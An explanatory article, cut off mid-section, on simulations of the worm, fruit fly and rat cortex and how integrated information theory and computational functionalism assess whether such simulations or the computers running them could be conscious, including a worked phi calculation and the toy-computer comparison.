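# Simulated worms, flies and cortical circuits as test cases for theories of consciousness

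## Connectomes, brain simulations and the theories that judge them

A brain simulation is a computer program that calculates, in small time steps, how the cells of a nervous system affect each other's electrical activity. Neuroscientists use these programs to learn how circuits produce behaviour, and for a few small animals they can now base the circuit on the anatomy of real specimens. Three projects show the range of these simulations. OpenWorm, an open-source collaboration, models the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* together with its body. Fly researchers built a model of the whole fruit fly brain from FlyWire, a map of the brain of one adult female *Drosophila melanogaster*. The Blue Brain Project, a Swiss programme, reconstructed a small block of rat cortex, the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain, with far more detail per cell.

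*Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (Farisco, Evers and Changeux, 2024) repeats a distinction that the philosopher Ned Block drew in 1995 between access consciousness and phenomenal consciousness. Access consciousness is the availability of a mental state for reasoning and for guiding speech and action. Phenomenal consciousness is what it is like to be in that state, such as the taste of sugar as opposed to the information that sugar is present. A programmer can inspect a model and see whether information about sugar reaches the parts that control movement. But the dispute over simulated nervous systems is about whether running one could produce phenomenal consciousness, which nobody has an agreed way to measure.

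### Neurons, synapses and the making of a connectome

A neuron is a cell that keeps a voltage across its outer membrane and passes signals to other cells. Many neurons signal with spikes, pulses of a millisecond or so that occur when the voltage crosses a threshold. Neurons pass signals to each other at synapses. At a chemical synapse, the sending neuron releases a neurotransmitter, a molecule that crosses a narrow gap and acts on receptors in the receiving neuron's membrane. The synapse is excitatory if this pushes the receiver's voltage towards the threshold, and inhibitory if it holds the voltage away from it. The effect depends on the receptors as well as the neurotransmitter. Glutamate, for example, excites most neurons in a mammal's brain, but fly researchers usually treat it as inhibitory because the receptors differ. Some neurons are also connected by electrical synapses, or gap junctions,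 which are pores that let current flow directly between cells.

A connectome is a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which, usually with the number of synapses per connection. The first came from the worm in 1986. *Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026) describes how researchers spent a decade printing electron microscope images of sliced worms and tracing the neurons across them with felt-tip pens. The worm has only 302 neurons, but the map was still incomplete. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, a major gap remained in the ventral nerve cord, and earlier attempts to fill it assumed without justification that a few traced neurons represented the rest.

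The modern procedure follows the same logic, but software does most of the tracing. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. Technicians chemically fix the dead brain, cut it into sections often just tens of nanometres thick and photograph each section in an electron microscope, which can resolve single synapses. A program then finds the cell boundaries in each image and works out which outlines in successive sections belong to the same neuron, a step called segmentation. Programs make mistakes, such as fusing two cells or cutting one in half, so people check and correct the result. This proofreading remains one of the main bottlenecks.

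The FlyWire map of an adult fruit fly's brain contains 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million chemical synapses, and took about 33 person-years of proofreading, according to *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024). Scientific American's *Largest Brain Map Ever Reveals Fruit Fly’s Neurons in Exquisite Detail* (2024) reports more than three million manual corrections. In its simplest form, the map is a table with a row and a column for every neuron, where each entry gives the strength of the connection between two neurons and most entries are zero.

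Even this map is not strictly complete. Software detected around 130 million synapses in the images, but Dorkenwald and colleagues could attach only 44.7 per cent of the receiving sites to a proofread neuron, because most of these sites lie on thin twigs that are hard to trace back to their cell. The map very likely includes the connections with many synapses but may miss weak ones. It also describes only one fly. Where it overlaps with an earlier partial map from another fly, strong connections largely agree, but the mushroom body, a structure involved in smell and memory, has almost twice as many neurons in the FlyWire animal.

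### What the map leaves out, and how a model fills it in

A wiring map records anatomy. It contains no voltages or spikes, and much of what determines them is invisible in an electron micrograph. Synapse counts are only a rough guide to how strongly one neuron drives another. The micrographs also don't show ion channels, the proteins that let charged particles through the membrane and so set how easily a neuron fires. Neurons also release neuromodulators and neuropeptides, molecules that can drift beyond the synapse and change the behaviour of many cells at once, and the map does not show which cells affect which others in this way. The worm's connectome includes gap junctions, but the fly's does not, because the images were too coarse to reveal them. This omission may matter a good deal. *Progress Towards Mammalian Whole-Brain Cellular Connectomics* notes that the worm's gap junctions form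 a network that does not follow the pattern of the chemical one, so it cannot be inferred from the synapses. And because the brain was dead when it was imaged, the map does not show how its connections would have changed with experience.

To simulate a connectome, modellers must supply the quantities it leaves out. Some values come from measurement. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) takes its resting voltage (−52 millivolts) and firing threshold (−45 millivolts) from earlier work on fly neurons and uses the same values for every neuron. Others come from fitting, in which a program adjusts unknown numbers until the model does what the animal does. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes a team that fixed the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained 50 versions of the model to process motion in simple films.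 Activity in the motion pathway then agreed closely with recordings from 26 earlier studies. A known weakness of fitting is that many different sets of numbers can reproduce the same recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude from this that modellers need experiments that disturb neurons as well as ones that only record them.

For the rest of the model, Shiu and colleagues assume that the effect of a connection is proportional to its synapse count, that each neuron is either excitatory or inhibitory depending on the transmitter a program predicted from the images, and that no neuron fires until something stimulates it. None of these assumptions is strictly true of a fly. They are defensible to the extent that the model's predictions hold up, and most of the predictions held up for the behaviours the team tested.

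The modeller must also decide how much of a neuron to represent. A point neuron has no shape. The most common kind, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, has a single voltage that rises and falls with incoming signals and leaks back towards its resting level. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes and the voltage resets. A multicompartment neuron instead divides the branching cell into many short segments and calculates the voltage of each from equations for its ion channels. A whole insect brain can be simulated with point neurons on modest hardware, but the theories disagree about whether point neurons leave out anything that matters for consciousness.

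### Animal, model and machine

The phrase "the simulation" can refer to three things. The modelled animal is the living worm, fly or piece of rat cortex that the simulation describes. The model is the simulated network, which consists of equations and parameters that represent neurons and synapses. The machine is the computer or chip that runs the model.

Suppose a researcher activates the sugar-sensing neurons in the fly model, and the simulated motor neurons that would extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, begin to fire. Is the simulation conscious of something sweet? This could be a question about the animal, the model or the machine. For the animal, the question is whether living flies experience sweetness, which running a simulation cannot answer. For the model, the question is whether any physical system with the organization its equations describe would have experiences, since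 equations in a file have none. For the machine, the question is whether the computer itself has the experience, and the physical arrangement of its transistors, memory and wires is nothing like that of a fly's brain.

Two simulations of the fly brain use much the same wiring but run on different machines. Shiu and colleagues ran their network with Brian2, a software package for ordinary computers, while *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) runs a fly connectome on a neuromorphic chip, which has many small spiking units working in parallel. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on organization has reason to give both runs the same verdict, whereas someone who thinks it depends on physical causal structure has to examine each machine separately. Farisco and colleagues report that integrated information theory excludes consciousness in a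 digital simulation of a brain but allows that a neuromorphic computer could be conscious if its physical elements are neuron-like. Loihi 2 is a digital chip, and it is not clear that it would qualify.

The terms "simulation" and "emulation" cause similar trouble. Zanichelli and colleagues say a simulation need only match the original's outputs, while an emulation must also produce them through the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of detail. This definition leaves open whether those dynamics must be in the model's variables or in the hardware that runs it, and much of the philosophical dispute is about this question.

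### What the theories take consciousness to depend on

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, starts from the features of experience and infers what a physical system needs in order to have it. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, list five features that they regard as self-evident: an experience exists for its subject, has parts, is specific, is unified, and has definite limits in content and pace. They match each feature with a physical requirement. The system must have cause-effect power over itself, meaning that its present state makes some of its own past and future states more likely than others, and this power must be irreducible. Integrated information, or phi, measures irreducibility as the amount of cause-effect structure lost when the system is divided where division does the least damage. Under the rule of exclusion,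 a set of units has an experience only if it has more integrated information than any set overlapping it; IIT calls such a set a complex. The same rule selects the grain, which is the size of the units and the length of the time steps. Tononi and Koch cite the cerebellum as evidence for the theory, because it holds 69 billion of the human brain's 86 billion neurons but works in largely independent modules and apparently contributes little to consciousness. Theories that stress communication between brain regions can also explain this, so it is not evidence for IIT alone.

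Computational functionalism is the view that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness, whatever the material. It defines a mental state by its causes, its effects on other states and the behaviour it produces, so neurons and silicon could in principle share the same state. The view does little by itself to specify which computations are the right ones. It also faces an old objection that almost any object performs almost any computation if its physical states are labelled inventively enough. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) respond by requiring intrinsic realization, which means roughly that the computation must belong to the system's own workings. Substrate may also matter more than functionalists once supposed. Farisco and colleagues cite the philosopher Rosa Cao, who argues that a complex,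 integrated function may constrain even the fine detail of whatever carries it out.

According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, the brain runs many specialized processes in parallel without consciousness. A state becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity and is broadcast to these processes, which can then use it for memory, planning or speech. Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux later proposed a neural version in which long-range neurons link distant areas of the cortex, and a stimulus that enters the workspace triggers a sudden "ignition" of activity. In IIT, as Tononi and Koch present it, neurons that stay silent but could have fired still contribute to an experience, whereas a workspace theorist looks for a signal that is actually sent. In a simulated brain, that means looking for bottlenecks and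 broadcasts. If a modeller disables a supposed workspace, the specialized parts should lose access to information they otherwise share.

Recurrent processing theory, associated with the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, holds that consciousness requires neither a brain-wide broadcast nor an ability to report. When light reaches the eye, activity first sweeps forward through the stages of the visual system. Lamme holds that this sweep can sort and identify objects without any experience of them, and that perception becomes conscious when later stages feed back to earlier ones. A connectome bears directly on the theory because it shows the feedback pathways. In the fly, Dorkenwald and colleagues found that half of all neurons in the optic lobes receive five or more synapses from cells that project back from the central brain. But the theory requires feedback activity that changes how the stimulus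 is processed, and establishing that requires a recording or a running model.

Higher-order theories, of which the philosopher David Rosenthal's is the best known, hold that consciousness depends on one mental state representing another. Seeing red is conscious when the subject also represents itself as seeing red; without that second representation, the perception can still guide behaviour but is not conscious. Some versions require a thought about the first state, others something closer to an inner perception of it. All of them need a mechanism that monitors the system's own states, which makes them demanding tests for small nervous systems. Circuitry that tracks sugar is easy to find in a fly, but circuitry that tracks the fly's own perception of sugar would be harder to find. A modeller who claimed to have found it would need to show that disturbing it changes something like confidence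 while leaving the perception intact.

Biological naturalism is the view that consciousness depends on properties of living systems. John Searle, who named the position, compared consciousness to digestion because he thought brains produce it through their biochemistry, and a program that models digestion does not digest anything. He thought an artefact could be conscious, but only if it duplicated the brain's causal powers and not merely its formal pattern. More recent defenders, including the neuroscientist Anil Seth, emphasize metabolism and the constant work by which an organism keeps itself alive. Kanai and Ma, who argue the other side, concede that a digital simulation may fail to be conscious if consciousness rests on chemistry or metabolic cycles. Biological naturalists need to identify which living property consciousness depends on and explain why a sufficiently detailed imitation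 of its effects would not be enough.

Several of these views can be combined. A functionalist may hold that global broadcast or self-monitoring is the computation that matters, in which case the quality of the model is decisive, since a model without that computation is not conscious. IIT and computational functionalism, however, cannot be combined. Tononi and Koch consider a computer that simulates a human brain down to the biophysics of its synapses, so that every relevant interaction has a counterpart in the program. They write that a functionalist should grant this computer the same consciousness as the person whose brain it simulates. They disagree because they consider the simulated interactions virtual, just as a simulated star does not bend space around the computer. In their view, only the computer's physical components have causal power, and they expect that power to be very small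 (the next section gives the calculation).

Kanai and Ma reply that the comparison assumes what it should prove. If consciousness is a matter of causal organization, then a machine that truly has that organization is conscious, whatever an observer calls it. The dispute is over whether a machine can really have an organization at the level of its program or only at the level of its hardware. Adding the missing gap junctions to a model of the fly brain could strengthen a functionalist's case that the model is conscious, but it would not change what IIT implies about the machine running the model unless the machine itself also changed.

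### The three projects side by side

The models differ so much in what they represent that a conclusion about one rarely applies to another. The table describes the fly model as Shiu and colleagues published it, with somewhat fewer neurons than the finished FlyWire map, and the rat model as the Blue Brain Project published it in 2015. Only the rat model is not based on a connectome. Its builders reconstructed the shapes of sample neurons, packed copies into a virtual block of tissue, and used an algorithm to place synapses where branches came close together.

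| Project | Neurons | Synapses | Source of the wiring | Neuron model | Body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWorm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | about 10,000 | Connectome from electron microscopy of several worms | Several versions, from integrate-and-fire to ion-channel models | Simulated muscles and body in fluid |
| Whole-brain fly model (*Drosophila*) | about 127,400 | about 50 million | FlyWire connectome of one adult female | Leaky integrate-and-fire point neurons | None in the original model |
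| Blue Brain (rat cortex) | about 31,000 | about 37 million | Algorithmic prediction from neuron shapes and tissue statistics | Multicompartment neurons with ion channels | None |

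## How integrated information theory judges a simulated network

Tononi and Koch had the Blue Brain Project in mind when they compared a simulated brain to a simulated star. Their essay, posted as a preprint in 2014 and published in 2015, cites a 2006 article on the project by its founder, Henry Markram. One of their figures shows a human brain, an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer, a Blue Brain model of a column of cortex, and four transistors under an electron microscope. In their view, anyone who wants to know what the supercomputer experiences should study the transistors and ignore the model of cortex.

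Tononi and Koch think that experience, like mass, is a property that a system has in itself, so a program that calculates a brain's causal power does not acquire that power. Similarly, a program can calculate precisely how a massive star bends space-time without bending space-time in the computer room. Tononi and Koch add that any phi computed for the simulated brain would be virtual too. So if somebody worked out phi for the network in the fly model, the number would describe living flies, as far as the model is accurate, or a chip physically wired like a fly's brain, but not the computer that ran the program.

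Functionalists reject the analogy, but Tononi and Koch have a second argument, about the computer itself. The computer is as real as a brain, and they accept that its physical parts have to be analysed. This means taking the transistors as elements, working out how each affects the others, and finding the set of elements and the time scale at which phi is highest. They did not calculate phi for any computer, but they "suspect" that this analysis would find many tiny complexes running at the speed of the computer's clock. They suspect this because digital circuits have small fan-in and fan-out, meaning that each gate receives few inputs and drives few outputs, whereas a cortical neuron has thousands of both. A modern processor's clock ticks billions of times a second, while they think the relevant time step for human experience is about a tenth of a second.

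They are more willing to attribute consciousness to the living animals that the simulations model. They think consciousness is probably widespread in the animal kingdom, and on their theory even a photodiode connected to a one-bit memory has a trace of it. A living worm or fly, with feedback among its neurons, would then very probably have some experience, though how much is a separate question. They note that a bee has about 800,000 nerve cells in dense feedback circuits, but leave open whether the central complex of its brain is more like the human cortex or the cerebellum.

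### From units to phi

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) gives a procedure that in principle applies to any set of interacting units. The analyst begins with a candidate set of units, such as neurons or logic gates, each with at least two possible states, and treats everything outside the set as fixed background. The analyst then needs the set's transition probabilities, which are the chances of each possible next state given each possible current state. Because passive observation reveals only the states that a system happens to visit, the analyst must set the units to each possible state in turn and record what follows. Every state gets equal weight, however rarely it occurs in practice.

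The next step measures how strongly the present state constrains the future. Let p be the probability of some next state given the present one, and let q be the average probability of that next state over all possible present states. The intrinsic information about this effect is

p × log₂(p / q).

The logarithm measures how far the present state raises the probability of a given next state above chance. The factor p lowers the score of a system that spreads its influence over many outcomes. The analyst keeps the next state with the highest score, then does the same for earlier states. For these, p is the probability that a given earlier state preceded the present one, and the logarithm compares the probability of the present state given that earlier state with its probability by chance.

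The analyst tests whether the set is one thing or several by cutting it, which means replacing the signals along some of the connections with random noise, in one direction or both. If the chosen effect had probability p before the cut and r after it, the loss is p × log₂(p / r), and there is a corresponding loss for the cause. The minimum partition is the cut with the smallest loss relative to the largest loss possible for a cut of its size. The system's integrated information, small phi, is the smaller of the cause and effect losses at that cut.

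To apply the exclusion rule, the analyst repeats these steps for every other candidate set and every grain, sets aside the units of the set with the highest small phi, and searches the remaining units for the next complex. Tononi and Koch give an example that uses an earlier version of the theory. Five small groups of units each have integrated information of 0.19, while the network they form together has only 0.03. The network therefore contains five complexes and no larger one, even though signals pass between the groups.

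The analyst calculates capital Phi last, by listing the cause and effect that each subset of units within a complex specifies (the distinctions) and the ways these overlap (the relations), then adding up their integrated information. According to IIT, the distinctions and relations together form a structure that is identical to the experience, and capital Phi measures how much experience there is.

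### Two units worked by hand

An example network has two units, A and B, each either ON or OFF. At each step, A takes B's previous state with probability 0.9 and the opposite state otherwise. B follows A's previous state in the same way, but with probability 0.8. Neither unit connects to itself, and both are now ON.

The chance that both will be ON at the next step is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The probability of reaching ON–ON from each of the four possible present states is 0.72, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.02, which average 0.25. The intrinsic information about this effect is therefore 0.72 × log₂(0.72 / 0.25), or about 1.10. The other three outcomes are less likely than chance and score below zero, so ON–ON is the effect state. If all four past states are equally likely to begin with, the probability that the pair was also ON–ON one step earlier is 0.72 too, so the intrinsic information about the cause is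 also about 1.10.

Two connections join the pair, so there are three ways to cut it. A unit whose input is noise comes ON half the time.

| Connection replaced by noise | Probability of ON–ON after the cut | Loss | Loss per connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| B to A | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Both | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.55 |

The weakest link is the less reliable connection, from A to B. Cutting it loses 0.49 on both the effect and cause sides, so the pair has a small phi of 0.49. The value would be the same if both units were OFF, which is why silent neurons can count as much as active ones in IIT.

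Unit A alone has no influence on its own next state, so its small phi is zero, and the same goes for B. If a third unit, C, copies A but sends nothing back, the three together also have a small phi of zero, because no connections run from C to A or B, so cutting in that direction changes nothing. The pair is therefore the complex, and C lies outside it even though it copies A. A set of units has a small phi above zero only if each part has a causal path to every other part.

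### A four-unit network and the computer that simulates it

Tononi and Koch's suspicion about digital machines still needed defending a decade after they stated it. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a classification of objections to machine consciousness, mentions that the philosopher David Chalmers publicly asked why von Neumann computers could not be conscious according to IIT. A von Neumann, or stored-program, computer keeps its instructions in memory and runs them on shared processing circuitry. Nearly all ordinary computers descend from this design.

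In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024, revised March 2025), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, including Tononi and Koch, designed a small network and a small stored-program computer that simulates it exactly. They applied the same IIT analysis to each. Four of the team, including Marshall and Findlay, describe the construction and results again in a later essay, *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*.

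The network consists of four binary units, P, Q, R and S, and plays the role that the modelled animal plays in a brain simulation. The computer that simulates it has 117 units. Four of these, P′, Q′, R′ and S′, sit in the data registers and hold the current state of the simulation. The network has 16 possible states, and the computer's program and instruction registers hold a table of what follows each one, with 16 rows of four entries. A multiplexer, which is a circuit that selects among inputs, combines the current state with this table to obtain the next state. Buffer units hold the result until the clock allows the data registers to copy it. The computer needs eight updates for every step of the network, but otherwise the two go through the same sequence of states indefinitely.

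The network and the computer simulating it have little in common in their causal structures. The network's four units form a single complex, with a capital Phi (Φ) that Marshall and colleagues describe as high for its size. The computer as a whole has a lowercase phi (φ) of zero. It divides into 24 complexes, each with a Φ of 6 or less and only a few distinctions and relations. These complexes do not add up to a larger experience, because no single complex contains them all. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a critique of IIT's case against functionalism, points out that a brain may also contain minor complexes. The computer differs from a brain because it has no major complex.

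The example with unit C helps to explain the zero. In an ordinary computer, the clock drives the registers but receives nothing back from them, and one such part is enough to reduce the whole machine's small phi to zero. Removing the clock from the candidate set does not raise small phi much. Marshall and colleagues identify another obstacle in the machine's bottlenecks, the central components through which most causal influence has to pass. A cut at a bottleneck severs few connections and leaves most of the structure on either side intact.

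To test whether the result depends on what the computer simulates, Findlay and colleagues replaced the first network with one whose units, W, X, Y and Z, follow Rule 110. This simple rule updates a row of cells from their neighbours and, with enough cells, can carry out any computation. The new network had a very different cause-effect structure from the first. The computer simulated it just as faithfully, but the computer's own complexes stayed small and much alike.

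The reason is that the whole computer's transition probabilities already cover every program that fits into its memory. A program is a pattern of states in the memory units, and the analyst obtains the probabilities by setting those units to every possible state. Loading a new program changes the machine's state but not its wiring, whereas going from PQRS to WXYZ means building a different network. This argument is incomplete, because phi depends on the current state as well as the wiring, and a program stored outside a candidate set is part of the fixed background that shapes how the set behaves. Marshall and colleagues therefore needed to check different states of the computer, and they report that it fragments in all of them.

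*What we are is more than what we do* (2021) had already concluded that a computer would probably break down into many parts "regardless of the software". If this is right, the same computer gets practically the same verdict whether it runs the worm, the fly, the rat cortex or payroll software. But the paper also says that an artificial brain made of silicon would be conscious as people are if its causal structure closely resembled a natural brain's, so the obstacle is the way conventional computers route their signals.

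Findlay and colleagues have shown that two systems can behave identically and still differ greatly in phi. Someone who rejects IIT can accept all of their calculations and still deny that phi measures experience. Critics also use this difference between behaviour and phi in the unfolding argument, which concerns whether any evidence could support IIT's verdict on such systems. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) discusses that argument from IIT's side.

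### Larger units and longer time steps

One could try to show that the computer has the same phi as the network it simulates by describing the computer more coarsely. IIT does not require the smallest units, and Tononi and Koch think the right level for human consciousness is probably neurons over a tenth of a second, not molecules over a nanosecond. In the computer, eight updates could count as one time step, and P′ and the circuitry that determines its next value could count as one large unit, with Q′, R′ and S′ treated the same way. At this grain the computer has four units that change exactly as P, Q, R and S do, so one might expect the same phi.

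Marshall and colleagues reply that a large unit may contain many small ones and last for many small steps, but it must have integrated cause-effect power of its own, judged by an adapted version of the requirements for a complex. Otherwise, they argue, the theory would build something irreducible out of components that are themselves mere collections. The toy computer fails this condition for the four variables it simulates. The circuitry that determines the next value of P′ includes the multiplexer and the clock, which also serve Q′, R′ and S′, and one piece of hardware cannot belong to four separate units at once. Marshall and colleagues find that the units the computer does have at larger grains do not correspond to these variables, and that the bottlenecks still prevent a complex with high Phi.

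The rescue fails if one accepts the condition on large units. That condition fits the rest of the theory, but it is a postulate about what counts as a unit, and no measurement on computers or brains independently supports it. A reader who accepts any grouping that predicts the machine's behaviour under intervention will find four good units in the data registers.

The choice of grain also affects how the theory judges the brain. If large units must themselves be integrated, someone has to show that a neuron is such a unit over a tenth of a second. Tononi and Koch call it likely that a neuron qualifies, and their prediction about human consciousness depends on it.

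### From 117 units to a real processor

Findlay and colleagues write in their abstract that a digital computer could simulate human behaviour without the experience, adding only tentatively, "possibly even by simulating the neurons in our brain". Marshall and colleagues conclude more firmly that standard digital architectures do not give rise to consciousness, however sophisticated their functions. They reason that one can enlarge the toy computer indefinitely to simulate any system to any precision, but the features that fragment it will remain.

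The computers that simulate worms and flies differ from the toy computer in design as well as size. The toy looks up its answers in a complete list of state transitions. For the worm's 302 neurons, with each simplified to ON or OFF, such a list would need 2³⁰² rows, or about 8 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Real simulation software calculates each neuron's next voltage from its inputs, on processors with arithmetic circuits, several cores and layers of fast memory. Like the toy, these processors have clocks and shared instruction circuitry, so it is reasonable to expect them to fragment in the same way. It is harder to say how large their largest complex would be, especially for graphics processors, which perform thousands of operations in parallel.

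Small fan-in and fan-out, the reason Tononi and Koch gave in 2014, is not enough to support this expectation. Soon after their preprint, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, defended his objection that by IIT's standards a simple error-correcting circuit, if large enough, would be vastly more conscious than a human being. Related examples include two-dimensional grids of logic gates in which each gate connects only to its nearest neighbours and so has very few inputs and outputs. According to *Integrated information theory*, by Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), the phi of such a grid grows without limit as one adds gates, even if all of them are inactive. The expectation therefore depends on whether a chip's connections run both ways and avoid bottlenecks, which has to be checked for each kind of chip. The cells of a memory chip, for instance, are laid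 out in a grid but connect to shared lines rather than to their neighbours, so they do not form this kind of grid.

Tononi answered Aaronson in a fourteen-page rebuttal, alternatively titled "the conscious grid", which accepts that the grid would be conscious, an implication most readers would take as a refutation of the theory. Barrett and colleagues soften this implication. They would not call an inactive grid richly conscious despite its high Phi, because its experience would be of an empty expanse that never changed. Their reading makes the theory easier to believe, but it also means that Phi alone does not indicate how rich a system's experience is. Judging a computer would then require knowing the full structure of its largest complexes and how that structure changes over time.

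Phi is hard to calculate for a processor because the number of candidate sets doubles with each added unit. The toy computer has about 1.7 × 10³⁵ of them, each with its own possible partitions, and a modern processor has billions of transistors. Marshall and colleagues explain that the toy's bottlenecks allowed them to take shortcuts. Chips modelled on nervous systems, which they exempt from their verdict, lack these bottlenecks and require the full calculation, so the present methods work best on systems with low phi.

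### Whether phi has a value for physical systems

Barrett and colleagues, including Anil Seth, are sympathetic to much of IIT and defend it against several common criticisms. But they argue that phi is not well defined for real physical systems, so it cannot yet be calculated for a brain, even with unlimited computing power.

The procedure needs transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state based on the present state alone. It therefore assumes that the system is Markovian, meaning that it has no memory beyond its present state. A neuron described only as spiking or silent violates this assumption, because whether it spikes in the next millisecond also depends on the voltage it has built up from earlier inputs. The formulas then give no unique answer. IIT compares all grains to find the one with the highest phi, so Barrett and colleagues conclude that a single grain with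 memory leaves the result undefined. Typical descriptions of brain activity have such memory. One proposed repair gives every possible past history equal weight, but the calculation then fails to settle on a stable value for some systems, such as a random walk.

The analyst could include the voltage in the description of the neuron. But voltage varies continuously, and the procedure gives every possible state the same prior probability, which is impossible for a quantity without fixed bounds. Dividing the voltage into a finite number of steps avoids this problem, though it is uncertain whether phi would stay bounded as the steps became finer. Assuming basic units that switch between states in discrete time also conflicts with physics, whose most successful fundamental theories describe continuous fields.

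Barrett and colleagues report that nobody has computed IIT's quantities for any real physical system, or for a realistic model of one. Findlay and colleagues compare a toy network of four units with a toy computer of 117 units, both built from units with no inner parts or memory. Extending their result to a person and a supercomputer requires assuming that the person's cortex resembles the network in the respects that matter and that the supercomputer resembles the toy computer.

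In one of several replies from supporters of IIT, Albantakis and colleagues recommend starting from the smallest units that an experimenter can observe and manipulate, so that the transition probabilities leave nothing out. Memory at a coarse grain is then a sign that the description has omitted something, such as the voltage, and a sufficiently fine description should remove the memory. This is a reasonable reply to the spiking neuron example, but it does not explain how to rank grains that still have memory, and it does not help with continuous fields.

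The machine is in some ways easier to analyze than the brain. Engineers design digital circuits to take discrete states at discrete times, and Marshall and colleagues point out that one can read the transition probabilities from the design without experiments. Some conclusions also need no calculation. If part of the machine sends signals to the rest but receives none back, the small phi of the whole is zero, assuming that the units are those specified in the design. Barrett and colleagues object to this assumption because logic gates consist of transistors, and transistors of smaller parts, and the theory requires a search through all these levels.

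For cases in between, Marshall and colleagues propose to estimate small phi by testing a sample of states and partitions, to report a margin of error, and to calibrate the estimates on networks small enough to calculate exactly. They also want to repeat the toy comparison with some randomness in both systems, since they now regard a degree of indeterminism as essential to a system's intrinsic cause-effect power. Digital circuits are designed to have as little randomness as possible. The original comparison used only deterministic units, so adding randomness may change the value for the four-unit network as well as the computer's.

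A revision of the theory could change the verdict even more. Barrett and colleagues mention a proposal to rebuild IIT in terms of the electromagnetic field, with neurons providing the structure that lets the field take on complex shapes. A running processor also has an electromagnetic field, but it is unknown whether that field would count for more or less under the revised theory than the transistors do under the current one. The analysis of the 117 units provides no evidence on this question.

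Tononi and Koch defend the extrapolation to machines more generally by comparing it to black holes, which physicists inferred from general relativity before anyone had confirmed them by observation. They argue that a theory of consciousness can likewise gain support from people, whose experiences are known, and then be extended to machines. The best support for IIT so far comes from the perturbational complexity index, which measures how varied and widespread the brain's electrical response is when researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse. The index is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakefulness, and doctors have begun to use it for patients with brain injuries. Marshall and colleagues count this as a prediction that IIT made before its rivals.

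Barrett and colleagues agree that the finding is encouraging, but they call the index a proxy for phi, not an approximation, since no known formula connects the two in a realistic brain. They add that the results also fit weaker versions of IIT and, arguably, global workspace theory. The index measures the pattern of a response, which a simulation can reproduce. A sufficiently accurate model of human cortex would respond to a simulated pulse much as living cortex does and get a similar score. IIT would still assign almost no phi to the machine running it. That judgment depends on exclusion and on the rules for choosing units, which the magnetic-pulse experiments do not test.

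## How functionalism judges a simulated network

A computational functionalist has reason to take seriously the possibility that an accurate model of cortex is conscious. The model's score on the perturbational complexity index is not such a reason, because a played-back recording of a brain's response would get the same score. On this view, a simulation can fail to be conscious in two ways. The modelled animal's own computations may be the wrong kind, in which case a perfect copy of them is no more conscious than the animal. Or the machine may reproduce the animal's activity without performing the computations that produced it. A functionalist can therefore doubt that any existing computer is conscious, and *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* separates objections to functionalism from objections to consciousness in digital machines.

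### Recordings, behaviour and mechanism

The least demanding way for a machine to reproduce a fly's response to sugar is to match one recorded run. A file that lists every spike in the fly's brain over ten seconds matches those ten seconds exactly, but playing it back gives the same spikes even if the experimenter now offers something bitter. A machine that matches the fly's behaviour gives the fly's output for every possible sequence of inputs, though it may produce that output differently, such as by looking it up in an enormous table. A machine that matches the fly's internal causal organization must meet a stricter condition. When somebody silences a neuron in the fly, holds one active or cuts a connection, the corresponding change to the machine must have the corresponding effects on both its inner states and its output.

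Earlier versions of functionalism required less. In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam identified a psychological state with its place in an abstract table of transitions, like the one that defines a Turing machine. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, a companion to their paper on simulated consciousness, reject this version because it ignores the mechanism that carries out the transitions. Earlier that year they had proposed a behavioural criterion called Canonical Functionalism, which counted two internal states as the same if they led to the same outputs under every possible future input. They now consider that criterion incomplete because a large enough lookup table satisfies it.

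Ma and Kanai's replacement has two conditions. First, the computation must not depend on anyone's labels. An observer can read a varying voltage as Beethoven's Fifth Symphony or as stock-market prices, and nothing about the voltage favours either reading. But a transistor has the same effect on the next transistor whatever anyone calls its two voltage levels. Second, the system must have several variables that constrain one another, and disturbing them must reveal how. A bimetallic strip that bends as it warms meets the first condition but not the second, because it has only one variable. A Hopfield network, a simple recurrent network that settles into one of several stored patterns, meets both, because it returns to its pattern after a small disturbance and moves to another after a large one. Ma and Kanai still do not consider a Hopfield network a plausible candidate for consciousness. Their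 conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a functionalist needs a further theory, such as global workspace theory, to identify the computations that matter.

### Four relations between a machine and an animal

Kanai and Ma distinguish four relations that people tend to conflate under the word "simulation". A laptop externally simulates a fly when a researcher interprets the numbers in its memory as voltages and spikes. This relation depends on the researcher's conventions, and a weather program simulates a storm in the same sense. The laptop implements the fly model's equations if its physical states correspond to the model's states and continue to correspond as both change, for every input and disturbance the equations cover. A correspondence worked out afterwards for one run does not count.

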